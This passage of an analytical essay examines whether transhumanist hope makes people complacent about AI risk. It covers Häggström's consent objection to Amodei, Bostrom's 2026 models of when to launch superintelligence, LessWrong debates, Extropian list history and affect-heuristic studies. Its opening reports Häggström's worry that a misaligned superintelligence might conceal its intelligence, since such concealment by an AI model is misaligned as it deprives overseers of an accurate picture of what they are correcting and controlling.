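Amodei said on a podcast that if such a system existed, people like him would know. Häggström answered that a misaligned superintelligence might hide how intelligent it was. He added that a growing body of research, some of it Anthropic's own, suggests that current systems are beginning to show the situational awareness they would need to do this. Anthropic has therefore helped find evidence of the danger while making its systems more capable.

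Amodei ends "The Adolescence of Technology" by saying he believes humanity finds the strength to prevail "seemingly at the last minute", and that "We have no time to lose." Häggström fears that a man who thinks this way may launch a superintelligence without asking the rest of us. Before any launch, Häggström would want the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Amodei has described the dangers in too much detail for anyone to say that he overlooked them out of hope. But unlike a patient who agrees to a risky operation, he would be accepting the risk for everyone.

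## 2026: Bostrom's argument for speed on behalf of people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper from early 2026, Bostrom thinks everyone alive is in roughly the position of a patient with severe heart disease, who may choose an operation that could kill her because the disease will kill her anyway. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, which a healthy person can safely refuse. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless something stops them from ageing. In the January debate, More had made a similar appeal, but Bostrom calculated how much risk it could justify.

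Bostrom takes the person-affecting view throughout, though it was only a side case in *Astronomical Waste*. He leaves out questions he calls "arcane", such as whether we live in a simulation, and says that his results don't by themselves support any policy. When readers on LessWrong objected to the person-affecting view, he replied that he wouldn't argue for it as the correct view either. He thought it might still deserve some weight in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which ethical theories hold seats.

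### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, and that with it medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 per cent, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People would then live about 1,400 years on average (1 divided by 0.0007). If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, life expectancy after launching is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 97 per cent.

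The limit depends heavily on the size of the gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, launching would raise life expectancy only if the risk were below 33 per cent. The general condition in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence (1/40), and m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch (1/1,400). The terms q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after the launch. If life were twice as good afterwards, the 33 per cent limit would rise to 67 per cent.

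If quality of life is equal, this is the rule that p must be below G/(G + L), where the gain G is 1,360 years and the loss L is 40 years. The loss is so small because the model leaves out future generations.

### How long to wait

In Bostrom's second model, waiting makes the launch safer, just as a patient might postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it. The risk of launching falls by a fixed proportion each year. If that proportion is 10 per cent, a risk of 50 per cent falls to 45 per cent after one year and 40.5 per cent after two. Until the launch, people keep dying at the existing rate. The table gives the delay that maximises life expectancy.

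| Risk if launched today | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 6.8 months | 8.2 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31.4 years | 15.5 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

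(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A reader pointed out that his formula gives the higher figure.)

If the risk of a failed launch is 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, waiting one year raises the chance of a successful launch by five percentage points. About 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, but half of them would have died in a failed launch anyway, so the wait lowers the share of people who survive by only about 1.25 points. Once the risk is down to about 19 per cent, waiting another year would save no more lives than it lost, and it is time to launch.

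Rearranging Bostrom's formula for the best date gives this stopping point as (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where r is the rate at which the risk declines. The starting risk does not appear in it, so someone who starts with a 50 per cent risk and someone who starts with a 95 per cent risk should both launch when the risk falls to 19 per cent, although the second has to wait six years longer.

This is why very slow and very fast progress both favour an early launch. If the risk falls by only 1 per cent a year, waiting achieves so little that anyone who puts the current risk below about 69 per cent should launch at once. If it falls by 90 per cent a year, it drops from 50 per cent to about 1 per cent in under two years, and waiting longer gains little. The longest waits come at rates in between. A recommendation to launch early can therefore mean either that little risk remains or that progress in reducing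 it is slow.

### What a year of life is worth

Few people care as much about a year of life in the distant future as about next year. If they care 3 per cent less about each further year into the future, and life after the launch is no better than before, they should be more willing to wait. With a risk of 50 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year, the best plan changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. Discounting at 3 per cent also lowers the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching, from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent, because a life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 undiscounted years and one of 40 years about 18.

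The best wait is shorter if life would be better after the launch. With the same discounting, someone who faces a 50 per cent risk falling by 10 per cent a year should wait 11.3 years if life would be no better afterwards, and 6.7 years if it would be twice as good. Even if it would be ten times as good, the best wait is still 4.1 years, because someone who dies in the launch gets none of the benefit. If the improvement is large enough, discounting shortens the wait instead of lengthening it, because impatient people want the better life to start soon.

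Many people would refuse a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom allows for this by making each extra year worth less than the one before. This moves the launch later again, from 6.7 years to 8.4 in the same example, when the risk would be about 21 per cent. He uses a fairly mild rate of decline from health economics. At that rate, a life 35 times as long is still worth about 14 times as much before discounting.

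Giving priority to the worst off generally favours an earlier launch, because the old and sick can't wait as long and people with miserable lives have less to lose. Bostrom considers an exception: if people have already had a full life by about 70, a failed launch mostly harms the young, and the best launch date is much later. He rejects this view because he thinks it is mainly illness and loneliness that make extra years less appealing in old age, and superintelligence might remove both. He cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they would risk younger people's lives to prolong them.

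### Swift to harbour, slow to berth

The models so far assume that somebody could launch AGI tomorrow. Bostrom then divides the time before launch into the years until AGI exists and any deliberate pause between building it and fully deploying it. He expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI arrives, because researchers can then examine the real system and use it in their work. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at 70 per cent a year for about four months, then by 25 per cent over the next year, then by 5 per cent a year for five years. The first two periods would cut a 50 per cent risk to 26 per cent. In this scenario, the best pause is 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20 or 50 per cent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 per cent.

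Bostrom argues that people should reach AGI quickly and then pause if time after AGI improves safety more than time before it. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI would normally take five years, with the risk falling by 5 per cent a year until then, but people could have it now. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, he calculates that they should take it now and pause for 1.3 years.

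The advice to pause is much harder to follow than the advice to hurry, and Bostrom's figures can be used to work out what happens if the pause fails. A typical person alive today has about a 72 per cent chance of living to see a successful launch if developers hurry and then pause, but a 50 per cent chance if they hurry and don't pause. If developers take the usual five years and launch without a pause, the chance is about 54 per cent, even after accounting for people who die in the meantime. So in this example, hurrying without a pause is worse than not hurrying, even for people alive today.

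Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive if the leading developer uses up its lead on precautions. But he says any current lead is a few months, so a pause of 1.3 years would require rivals to agree or governments to apply pressure. He lists many ways such a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and discredit later attempts, push research into secret or military projects, become a permanent ban, or allow computing power to accumulate and make progress explosive afterwards. These worries are reasonable, but anyone who shares them should also doubt that the necessary pause would happen after a rush to AGI.

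In a further model, the length of the pause depends on test results. Researchers test the system each time they cut its risk by another fifth, and they launch sooner if it keeps passing. This is better than choosing a date in advance if developers act on the results. But a system with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone would still pass four tests in five, and Bostrom accepts that such tests usually can't distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent risk.

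### Children, and everyone after them

In the LessWrong discussion, Jan Kulveit objected that besides long and pleasant lives for themselves, ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Kulveit thought Bostrom was treating humanity like a patient whose wishes don't count in the decision to operate.

Bostrom replied that people love their parents as well as their children, and that parents need an earlier launch, so these concerns conflict. He said the wish for the world not to end belonged in the impersonal analysis, which he had left for later. This second reply is unconvincing because the people who have that wish are alive now. If a grandmother would rather die at 85 than put humanity at risk, a calculation on behalf of existing people should count her preference.

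Even a modest preference of this kind makes a large difference. Another reader supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk started at 20 per cent and fell by 10 per cent a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. They could still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6 per cent instead of 19 per cent.

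The LessWrong user habryka compared the person-affecting view to that of a sociopath willing to kill anyone who stood in his way. He added that earlier generations who reasoned like this would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments spend far less on preventing climate change and storing nuclear waste than on their present citizens. He thought that counting only existing citizens was a less bad description of politics than counting all possible future people equally. Habryka said that practically any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if all those now alive went on to live happily, a case much like Parfit's. He didn't claim that people give future generations equal weight. Bostrom's spending examples show that people give the future a low weight, but in his models he gives future people none.

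### The 97 per cent and the other guesses

One reader noticed a footnote in which Bostrom treats the probability of doom as the share of the population expected to die. On that reading, the first model also implies that a launch is worthwhile if it is certain to kill 97 per cent of people and gives the rest 1,400 years of life. Most people would find that monstrous, although, unlike extinction, it would leave survivors who could have children.

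Bostrom answered that it would be highly misleading to say the model shows that a 97 per cent risk is "acceptable". The model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and his later models include some of what it leaves out. He also thought there might be a moral difference between killing a random part of the population and letting technology continue. The reader pointed out that launching can still be optimal at a high risk in the later models. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when the risk is still 32 per cent.

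Other readers questioned the inputs. Bostrom agreed that he had picked the figure of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily and advised people not to dwell on exact numbers. With a 3 per cent discount rate, the choice makes little difference, since replacing 1,400 years with a billion raises the limit for launching now rather than never only from about 44 per cent to 45.

Who gets the extra years matters far more. One reader asked what would happen if only 3,000 billionaires got them. Average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours, and the limit in the first model would fall from 97 per cent to about 1 in 80,000. The models also leave out fates worse than death, such as being mistreated by a few powerful people whom a superintelligence obeys.

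Bostrom's treatment of life extension without superintelligence is also incomplete. He says it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch superintelligence if people became confident that medicine would soon slow age-related decline by 90 per cent. This supports Wood's idea that progress against ageing should make people more patient. But Bostrom gives no probability for such a breakthrough, although he builds eight scenarios for how AI safety might progress. When a reader complained, he had no numbers to add, though he did say that current cryonics has a "somewhat decent chance" of preserving people well enough.

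### Häggström on consent

Häggström counts Bostrom among the people who have most influenced his views on AI, and the paper infuriated him. He calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", because Bostrom can answer any critic of haste by saying he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom conceded on LessWrong that people might well quote the paper more loosely than its assumptions allow.

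Some of Bostrom's wording contributes to this. In his conclusion, he calls surgery the appropriate analogy without adding that this depends on the person-affecting view. In the copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on his website, he writes that it "becomes clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. In the copy he posted for discussion, he writes "plausible" instead, and models with guessed inputs can't support a stronger claim.

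Häggström also doubts that the calculation reflects what people want. He imagines asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He expects the person to ask rudely what he has been smoking, rather than accept a 95 per cent chance or even 1 per cent. An advocate of the calculation could say that people misunderstand their own interests, but Häggström considers that a kind of paternalism he can't accept when everyone might die as a result.

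Häggström is most shocked that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Bostrom had told Kulveit that one can weigh the risks of an operation without settling who should decide. That is true, but the surgery analogy is attractive largely because the patient decides for herself, and most of the people facing the risks of AI would have no say. Häggström fears that policymakers will use the paper as a guide, and that it will encourage Amodei in particular to press on.

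### Wealth or longer lives

The economist Charles Jones also weighed the benefits of AI against the risk of extinction, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). According to Bostrom's summary, Jones considers a planner who wants to maximize total well-being. The planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but has a constant chance of causing extinction each year. The answer depends strongly on how quickly the value of extra wealth falls as people get richer.

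Suppose the AI makes everyone 10 per cent richer each year and has a 1 per cent yearly chance of killing them all. The planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the 1 per cent risk then cancels out the 10 per cent gain. Suppose this ratio starts at six. It rises as people get richer, because extra money matters less to them compared with staying alive. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, the ratio reaches ten after 40 years, and the total risk of extinction by then is 33 per cent. If each doubling adds half as much as the previous one, the ratio reaches ten in about four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 per cent.

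Jones's planner tolerates far more risk if AI also reduces deaths, because a rich person gains little from becoming richer but may gain a great deal from not dying. Bostrom's argument also depends mainly on the prospect of longer lives. Someone who expects AI to bring wealth but no cure for ageing should therefore accept much less danger than a life-extension advocate who thinks the risk is the same.

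### Is this complacency?

Bostrom is open about the risk of extinction. His tables cover probabilities from 1 to 99 per cent, so readers can look up the one they believe. If hope has distorted his analysis, it is more likely to have affected his other assumptions, such as that superintelligence would soon cure ageing, that everyone would receive the cure, and that safety research would speed up once AGI existed. He gives plausible reasons for the last of these, but the rates of progress in his scenarios are invented.

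In Bostrom's second model, most of this enormous hope has little effect on how much risk a person should accept. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, someone who expects to live another 80 years after a successful launch should wait until the risk is about 10 per cent. Someone who expects 1,400 years should launch at about 19 per cent, and so should someone who expects to live forever. A longer future increases what a person would lose by dying while waiting, but it also increases what they would lose in a failed launch by nearly the same proportion.

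The paper is therefore mostly a case of openly accepting a risk, and the best objections to it concern whose interests count and who decides. But a developer could still use it complacently. Suppose a company thinks the risk is 50 per cent, has a three-month lead and has no agreement with its rivals. If it cites Bostrom as a reason to hurry, it is being complacent about effort, because it is relying on a pause it has no good reason to expect.

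## What the life stories can show about hope and complacency

In 2003 Bostrom put safety before speed, and in 2026 he worked out when people alive today should prefer an early launch of superintelligence. He had very high hopes for it both times. People who argue about whether hope makes transhumanists complacent usually cite careers like his or Yudkowsky's, so it matters how much evidence a career can provide.

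### What each hypothesis predicts

Suppose two people have seen the same evidence about AI and differ only in how good they think a good outcome would be. If hope makes people complacent, the more hopeful person will tend to think disaster less likely, or do less to prevent it. If hope makes people vigilant, she will tend to worry more and do more, because she has more to lose. If hope makes no difference, the two will usually agree.

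Yudkowsky later became alarmed without giving up his hope, which is surprising if hope breeds complacency. An earlier exchange is surprising for the same reason. On 4 December 1998, Bostrom replied to Yudkowsky in a discussion of Yudkowsky's old argument that people needed a singularity to find the true morality. Bostrom wrote that if postponing the singularity by a year would dramatically raise everyone's chance of surviving it, he was "pretty sure" that waiting would be right. He thought it would be good if superintelligent posthumans came to exist, but he also hoped that the people on the list would get to become posthumans themselves, and this second hope was his reason for waiting.

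If hope makes people vigilant, Yudkowsky is a surprising case, because he hoped for as much as anyone on the list and wanted no delay at all. So is the 1990s Extropian who welcomed e/acc at Turing Church.

Even if hope had no effect on concern about AI risk, other reasons could explain why any one person became worried or stayed calm over their career. Evidence that hope does have an effect therefore has to come from how someone reasoned. Yudkowsky gave some in 1998, when he admitted that his desires had influenced his belief in his own survival.

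One hopeful person who becomes alarmed refutes the claim that hope always blinds people, but hope could still make blindness more likely. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30 per cent of hopeful people become alarmed if hope breeds complacency, and 50 per cent if it makes no difference. The case of an alarmed person such as Yudkowsky is then evidence for "no difference" by five to three, and that of a calmer person such as Kurzweil is evidence for complacency by seven to five, so the two nearly cancel out. Even if twenty independent careers split exactly as the complacency hypothesis predicts, with six people alarmed and fourteen calm, they would favour that hypothesis by only about five to one.

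The 50 per cent figure represents how often people without such hopes become alarmed. Histories of the Extropians contain hardly any of those people, so the figure has to come from another source. A calm person may also have judged the evidence correctly, so calm is not the same as complacency.

### One belief behind both hope and fear

People who expect AI to be a minor convenience have little to hope for or fear from it. *Transhumanism and AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that transhumanism and AI safety attract similar people, who think about the long term, take the power of technology seriously, and follow an argument even when its conclusion sounds like science fiction. If that is right, the same people will often feel both hope and worry, even if neither affects the other.

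This common cause can also hide an effect in the opposite direction. In a group of 1,000 people, for example, 200 might believe that AI will be powerful.

| | Hopeful people | Worried | Other people | Worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe AI will be powerful | 120 | 48 (40%) | 80 | 52 (65%) |
| Don't believe it | 80 | 4 (5%) | 720 | 36 (5%) |
| Everyone | 200 | 52 (26%) | 800 | 88 (11%) |

Among believers, hopeful people are much less likely to be worried than the rest, and among disbelievers, hope makes no difference. Yet overall, hopeful people are more than twice as likely to be worried as everybody else. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because believers make up 60 per cent of the hopeful people but only 10 per cent of the others, and believers are ten times as likely as disbelievers to be worried.

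If the example's 200 believers and 800 disbelievers were all hopeful, 120 people would be worried (80 believers and 40 disbelievers). If none were hopeful, 170 would be worried. Hope therefore reduces the number of worried people by 50, provided that the hopeful people and the others don't differ in some further way. The totals alone, by contrast, would suggest that hope increases worry.

The calculation also assumes that hope doesn't produce the belief that AI will be powerful. The forecasters on Pattie Maes's list may have believed in machine minds partly because they wanted to live in one. If people come to believe that AI will be powerful because they want to be rescued from death, and the belief then makes them worry, hope causes some of the extra worry in the totals, and sorting people by belief hides that effect. Knowing which came first could help to settle this. A cryonicist who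 signed up long before taking any interest in AI had the hope first, whereas someone who began to hope for a longer life after reading about superintelligence had the belief first.

### Who gets remembered

In March 1999, in a thread about Yudkowsky's plans for AI, a list member named Billy Brown wrote that he saw little chance of the singularity being bad for people. He expected a self-improving AI to move so quickly to some exotic technology that it wouldn't care about its supply of atoms. Bostrom replied that if the AI were even slightly better off with our atoms than without them, we could all be dead, unless people had been wise enough to make it ethical. Bostrom later wrote a best-seller on the subject, while Brown is little known outside the archive, so a history based on famous people will include Bostrom's worry but miss Brown's confidence.

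Grace (2017) argues in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* that quotations from big names can't show how common worry is among AI researchers, because readers don't know how many big names there are or how their opinions were selected for publication. The quotations can still show that worry is no longer a fringe view.

The distortion can be large. Suppose that a tenth of the list's roughly 2,000 authors became alarmed about AI, and that 5 per cent of the alarmed authors became famous, compared with 1 per cent of the calm ones. A historian who studied only the famous authors would find ten alarmed and eighteen calm, or 36 per cent alarmed, when the true figure was 10 per cent. The bias would run the other way if people became famous mainly by founding AI companies. Ordinary members weren't uniformly cheerful either. Reynolds (2008), in *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, was surprised that almost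 a third of respondents to a World Transhumanist Association survey expected technology to bring "cataclysmic" social change by 2040.

Even a complete archive would give more weight to the members who wrote the most. Wilson (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, forwarded the list's own count for a quiet period in May and June. Twenty-one people posted 24 messages, and ten of those people wrote three-quarters of the text. The count doesn't include subscribers who only read.

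Studying only list members would create a different illusion. Suppose that half of all people are hopeful about AI, half are worried, and the two are unrelated, so that a quarter of people are both, a quarter are only hopeful, a quarter are only worried, and a quarter are neither. If everyone except the last group joins a list about the future, half of the hopeful members will be worried, compared with all of the other members. Hope would appear to halve the rate of worry, even though it has no effect on it.

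### People who learned from each other

Bostrom and Yudkowsky shouldn't be counted as two independent cases of hopeful people becoming alarmed, because they had been arguing about superintelligence since at least 1998. A commenter on lukeprog's timeline of early writings on AI risk suggests that such records could help estimate how often people reach their conclusions about AI risk independently. This matters for the earlier example, because if twenty members influence each other so strongly that their views carry only as much information as those of five independent people, the five-to-one advantage falls to about one and a half to one.

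Goertzel, Hanson and More also encountered Yudkowsky's arguments on the list but did not become alarmed. A researcher who counted only the people Yudkowsky persuaded would overstate how much the list members' views depended on his.

### Accounts written afterwards

In 2008, about six years after he changed his mind, Yudkowsky described the change in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He says he refused at the time to tell himself he had almost destroyed the world, because this would have made him too important. He also refused to excuse himself on the grounds that he had no code ready to run. This is unusually scrupulous, but it also shows that he was choosing between versions of the story from the beginning.

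A person who has changed his mind knows the outcome and will naturally look for what led to it. He may forget objections he dismissed, or doubts that didn't change his views. There is also no matching memoir from Billy Brown. People seldom write essays about hearing a frightening argument and carrying on as before, so published memoirs make it look as though arguments change minds more often than they do.

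### Politics, money, status, age and temperament

Libertarian politics shapes people's demands more directly than their fears, so a worried libertarian can look complacent. Political views also don't reliably predict enthusiasm for AI. According to IEET's *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, radical leftists in one survey were more likely than everyone else to support singularitarianism, perhaps because the revolutionary left has long liked the idea of a sudden break with the existing order.

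Max More and another graduate student started the Extropy Institute with no money, as he recalls in a comment at The Roots of Progress. Silicon Valley only later gave millions to organisations that grew out of the movement. The early Extropians therefore had little financial reason to praise AI or to fear it. Later members could have a financial reason to do either. Verdon's company needs customers for AI hardware, while a research institute that works on the dangers of AI needs donors who take those dangers seriously.

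Perry Metzger may combine several of these differences. In May 2001, More wrote that Metzger had started the Extropians' list, posted an enormous amount, then gone "cold turkey", and seemed to have made plenty of money since. He is very probably the Perry Metzger who chairs Alliance for the Future. If so, hope might explain his opposition to alarm about AI, but his politics or his AI start-up might explain it equally well. So might his having stopped reading the list before Yudkowsky's ideas about Friendly AI had spread far.

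Concern for status can push people toward worrying about AI or away from it. Yudkowsky blamed part of his six-year delay on the fear of losing status among people who wanted to build AGI. In a community that worries about AI, someone might instead lose status by being calm.

Older people have a reason to hurry that has nothing to do with misjudging the danger. Max More was already publishing *Extropy* when Yudkowsky was about nine, so More has less time to wait for a cure for ageing. Researchers comparing older and younger transhumanists could easily mistake this for the effect of hope. Samples can also lean heavily towards the young. In one survey that IEET published, 55 per cent of respondents were under 30. But age doesn't explain the 1998 argument, in which Yudkowsky, at 19, wanted to rush and Bostrom, at 25, would have waited.

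Temperament may explain more of it. In December 1998 Yudkowsky gave a 1 per cent chance that building constraints into an AI could bring people "paradise" where the alternative was extermination. In 2025 he wrote that a superintelligence built with current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. His conclusion had reversed, but he was close to certain both times. Bostrom hedged in 1998 and was still hedging in 2026. If some people are drawn to extreme conclusions of either kind, many of the most fervent worriers will once have been among the most fervent hopers. Their hope will seem to have turned into vigilance, when the real cause is their attraction to certainty.

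### Arguments, incentives or company

A change in someone's view of AI has at least three possible explanations, and each leaves different evidence. If an argument changed their mind, the change should come soon after they heard or finally understood it, and their other beliefs that rest on the same premise should change too. If incentives changed their mind, the change should follow a new job, donor or audience, and should suit it. If new friends changed their mind, the change should come after they joined that circle, and they should also adopt some of its unrelated opinions.

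The archived exchange of December 1998 makes Yudkowsky's case harder to explain by arguments. Bostrom told him that a sufficiently intelligent machine might well recognise good and bad, but that whether it was motivated to act accordingly was "a different question". Bostrom wanted programmers to build in strong moral drives and a high value for human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) replied on 6 December that this was "exactly the wrong answer". He imagined programmers defining "human" too rigidly, so that the machine kept people alive for trillions of years, forbade them to change even enough to relieve their boredom, and left them screaming. He wanted an AI to look for correct answers rather than hold a particular set of values.

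The next day Bostrom (1998) suggested safeguards, such as a clause letting people overrule the machine's other laws by democratic decision. He admitted that a mistake in the machine's values could be fatal. He thought people should put human survival first even if that were slightly immoral, because they want to survive, and he would not vote for a policy of deliberately sacrificing ourselves. He hoped to write a paper over the Christmas holiday on controlling a superintelligence.

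So by late 2002, Yudkowsky had known for nearly four years of the argument that a machine could understand morality without caring about it. In an earlier reply to Bostrom, he had also agreed that his case for the singularity would fail if people already knew some moral truths, though he didn't accept that they did. Hearing the argument was therefore not enough to change his mind. The argument may still have changed it later, if he needed the idea of an optimisation process before he could picture what Bostrom had described. That would make it harder to test whether arguments changed people's minds, because an archive records when someone heard an argument but seldom when they understood it.

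The message of 6 December contains better evidence of wishful thinking than anything in the outline of his career. He examined Bostrom's plan closely and found a horrifying way for it to fail. When Bostrom said that a badly built superintelligence might not be moral, he replied "I hope not" and suggested that building it badly would mean giving it arbitrary rules in the first place. He had already conceded that superintelligences unbound by morality would be a real problem, and that he saw no way of finding out "short of trying it". He held the plan he disliked to a much stricter standard than the one he liked. A reader can check for this kind of double standard without knowing how dangerous AI really is, and without comparing Yudkowsky with anybody else. (It isn't proof that hope was responsible, since people also apply double standards out of stubbornness.)

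The dates are better evidence about incentives. On 1 September 1999, in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked the list how the Extropy Institute and similar organisations had begun, who had founded them and where they had found their early funders. He had been calling for speed since 1996, so he can't have adopted that view to protect an institute he was still learning how to set up. By 2002 he had an institute, and his change of mind went against its plan to build a superintelligence as soon as it had the money. A record of when each of its main donors arrived, and what they had been told, would show whether caution had also begun to attract donations.

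The dates also weaken Gleiberman's claim that talk of safety was a strategy for winning respectability, though they don't rule it out. James Hughes wrote his strategy paper in 2002, the year when Bostrom published his list of existential risks and Yudkowsky, by his own account, changed his mind. That timing seems to support her claim, but Bostrom was already asking for precautions in messages from December 1998, more than three years before Hughes's paper. He was writing to Extropians, who had little need to be persuaded that transhumanism was respectable. However, also in 1998, he had founded an association partly to make transhumanism more respectable.

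Even when we know which came first, someone's views or their incentives, we may not be able to tell whether they hold those views because of the arguments or the incentives. Matthew Barnett, a critic of calls to slow AI down, co-founded an AI start-up. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he says that a prominent effective altruist then publicly called him a "sellout and traitor" over what he regards as a measured academic disagreement. If he published his views before he had a company, the company can't have created them, but it could still make him slower to give them up. Someone with those views is also the sort of person who would start such a company, so the match between his beliefs and his interests is poor evidence of which came first.

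The effect of the company people kept would be easier to test, because the archive shows roughly when members stopped posting. People who left before September 2000, when Yudkowsky was warning the list about indifferent machines, missed several years of talk about the danger. If company matters, they should be less worried today than otherwise similar members who stayed. Metzger would count as someone who left early, but one would have to check whether he left because he already disagreed.

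### What a better study would need

A researcher would need a record of everyone who belonged to the list, including people who never became famous and people who only read it. No such record seems to be public. The surviving messages could substitute for it, but they have gaps. In August 1996 More told a member that no archive existed for the list's first five years. In 1999, however, he told Yudkowsky that he had practically everything since 1991 or 1992 himself and believed that at least a couple of others did too. According to a comment beneath *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, about a year and a half of messages is also missing between the old archive and its successor.

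If More still has his copies, researchers could use them, but they ought to ask the authors first, because a 1996 message, *History/archive of list*, describes the early list as "private". The magazine *Extropy* could partly make up for the missing material. Deku-shrub, a transhumanist who runs a wiki about the movement, has pieced together most of the early issues from 1988 to 1996, though they show only what the editors chose to print.

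The World Transhumanist Association would be a useful second source. Hughes (2007) reports that more than 1,100 members answered its surveys of 2004 and 2005, and that 45 per cent of the membership lived in the United States. If the association kept names with the answers, and the members agreed, researchers could ask the same people about AI now.

At least two people should then read the posts without knowing who wrote them or what became of the writer. For each post, they would separately record how good the writer thought a good outcome would be, how likely a disaster was, how powerful AI would become and what people should do. Bostrom's message of 4 December 1998 expresses great hope and a willingness to wait a year, but gives no probability of disaster. Most posts would have similar gaps, and the readers should record the answer as missing instead of assuming the writer was unworried.

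The next step, finding out what all these people think today, would take the most work. If 40 per cent of hopeful members and 50 per cent of the others are worried about AI risk, a study needs nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and more if members influenced one another. A table of famous veterans would be too small, but a list with 2,000 authors might just supply enough people.

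The study would also need people who resembled the Extropians but did not share their hopes. Wilson forwarded the Extropians' statistics to one possible comparison group, the Cypherpunks, a mailing list for people who wanted to protect privacy with cryptography. Its members were often libertarian programmers too, so comparing the two lists would remove much of the difference in politics and skills. Anyone on both lists would have to be counted by what they wrote about AI rather than by list.

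Even with all this, hope isn't assigned at random, though serious illness might come closest to that. A member who learns that she has five years to live has much more to gain from a quick cure, but her diagnosis is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous. If she then starts to say that disaster is unlikely, her hope has probably distorted her judgement. If she still puts the chance of disaster at 20 per cent and is only more willing to take it, she isn't complacent about the odds, and is in much the same position as Bostrom's heart patient.

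## What surveys and experiments show about hope and perceived risk

Psychologists have studied the bias that critics suspect in transhumanists, though mostly in judgments about cars, cigarettes and nuclear power. The affect heuristic is the habit of judging both the risk and the benefit of something by one overall feeling about it. The more people like nuclear power, for example, the more useful and the safer they tend to think it is. If transhumanists judge AI this way, their hopes for it will lower their estimates of its danger, as critics who make the probability version of the complacency charge predict.

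### One feeling for two judgements

Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, examined earlier researchers' observation that people who think a technology is high in risk tend to think it is low in benefit, and vice versa. The pattern held on two measures and was linked to a person's overall opinion of the technology.

This is odd, because in the real world risk and benefit should rise together if they are related at all. People accept dangerous things that benefit them a lot, and usually ban things that are both dangerous and useless. But people may not be misjudging the risk. Someone rating the risk of a vaccine may subtract its benefits and answer how bad it is on balance. She would then give a low number even if she knew exactly how often the vaccine harms people.

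Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tried to rule out this explanation by giving people less time to think. In their first experiment, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated 23 things, from bicycles to nuclear power plants, for risk and for benefit to society. About half of the students saw a clock that allowed 5.2 seconds for each rating. For each item, the researchers checked whether students who thought it more beneficial also thought it less risky. A correlation of −1 would mean a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would mean none. The average correlation was −0.37 with the clock and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 with the clock and slightly above zero without it.

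The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one rating that goes with variation in the other, which is about 14 per cent for −0.37 and 1.4 per cent for −0.12. So when students could take their time, their rating of an item's benefits barely predicted their rating of its risks.

This offers only weak reassurance about people who have thought about AI for years, because the unhurried students spent just five and a half seconds or so on each rating, compared with about four and a half in the hurried group. Each group also had fewer than thirty people, so the correlation for any single item is very imprecise.

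### Reading only about benefits

The second experiment is closer to the question about hope, because Finucane and colleagues changed what people believed about benefits. More than 200 students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Some read only that the benefits were high, and others only that the benefits were low, that the risks were high, or that the risks were low. The text on the high benefits of nuclear power said that nuclear power did not depend on imported oil and could meet growing demand, and left out accidents and waste.

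Reading about a technology's benefits can change people's opinion of its risk, which suggests that they do not judge the two separately. In an experiment with three technologies and four kinds of text, the average for the judgement that the text did not address moved as the affect heuristic predicts in ten of the twelve combinations. Individuals were less consistent. The texts changed the intended judgement in only half of 657 attempts. When they did, the other judgement moved in the predicted direction 45 per cent of the time and in the opposite direction 23 per cent of the time.

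Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain.

| What people read | The other judgement | Average change on the ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits are high | Risk | Down 0.62 |
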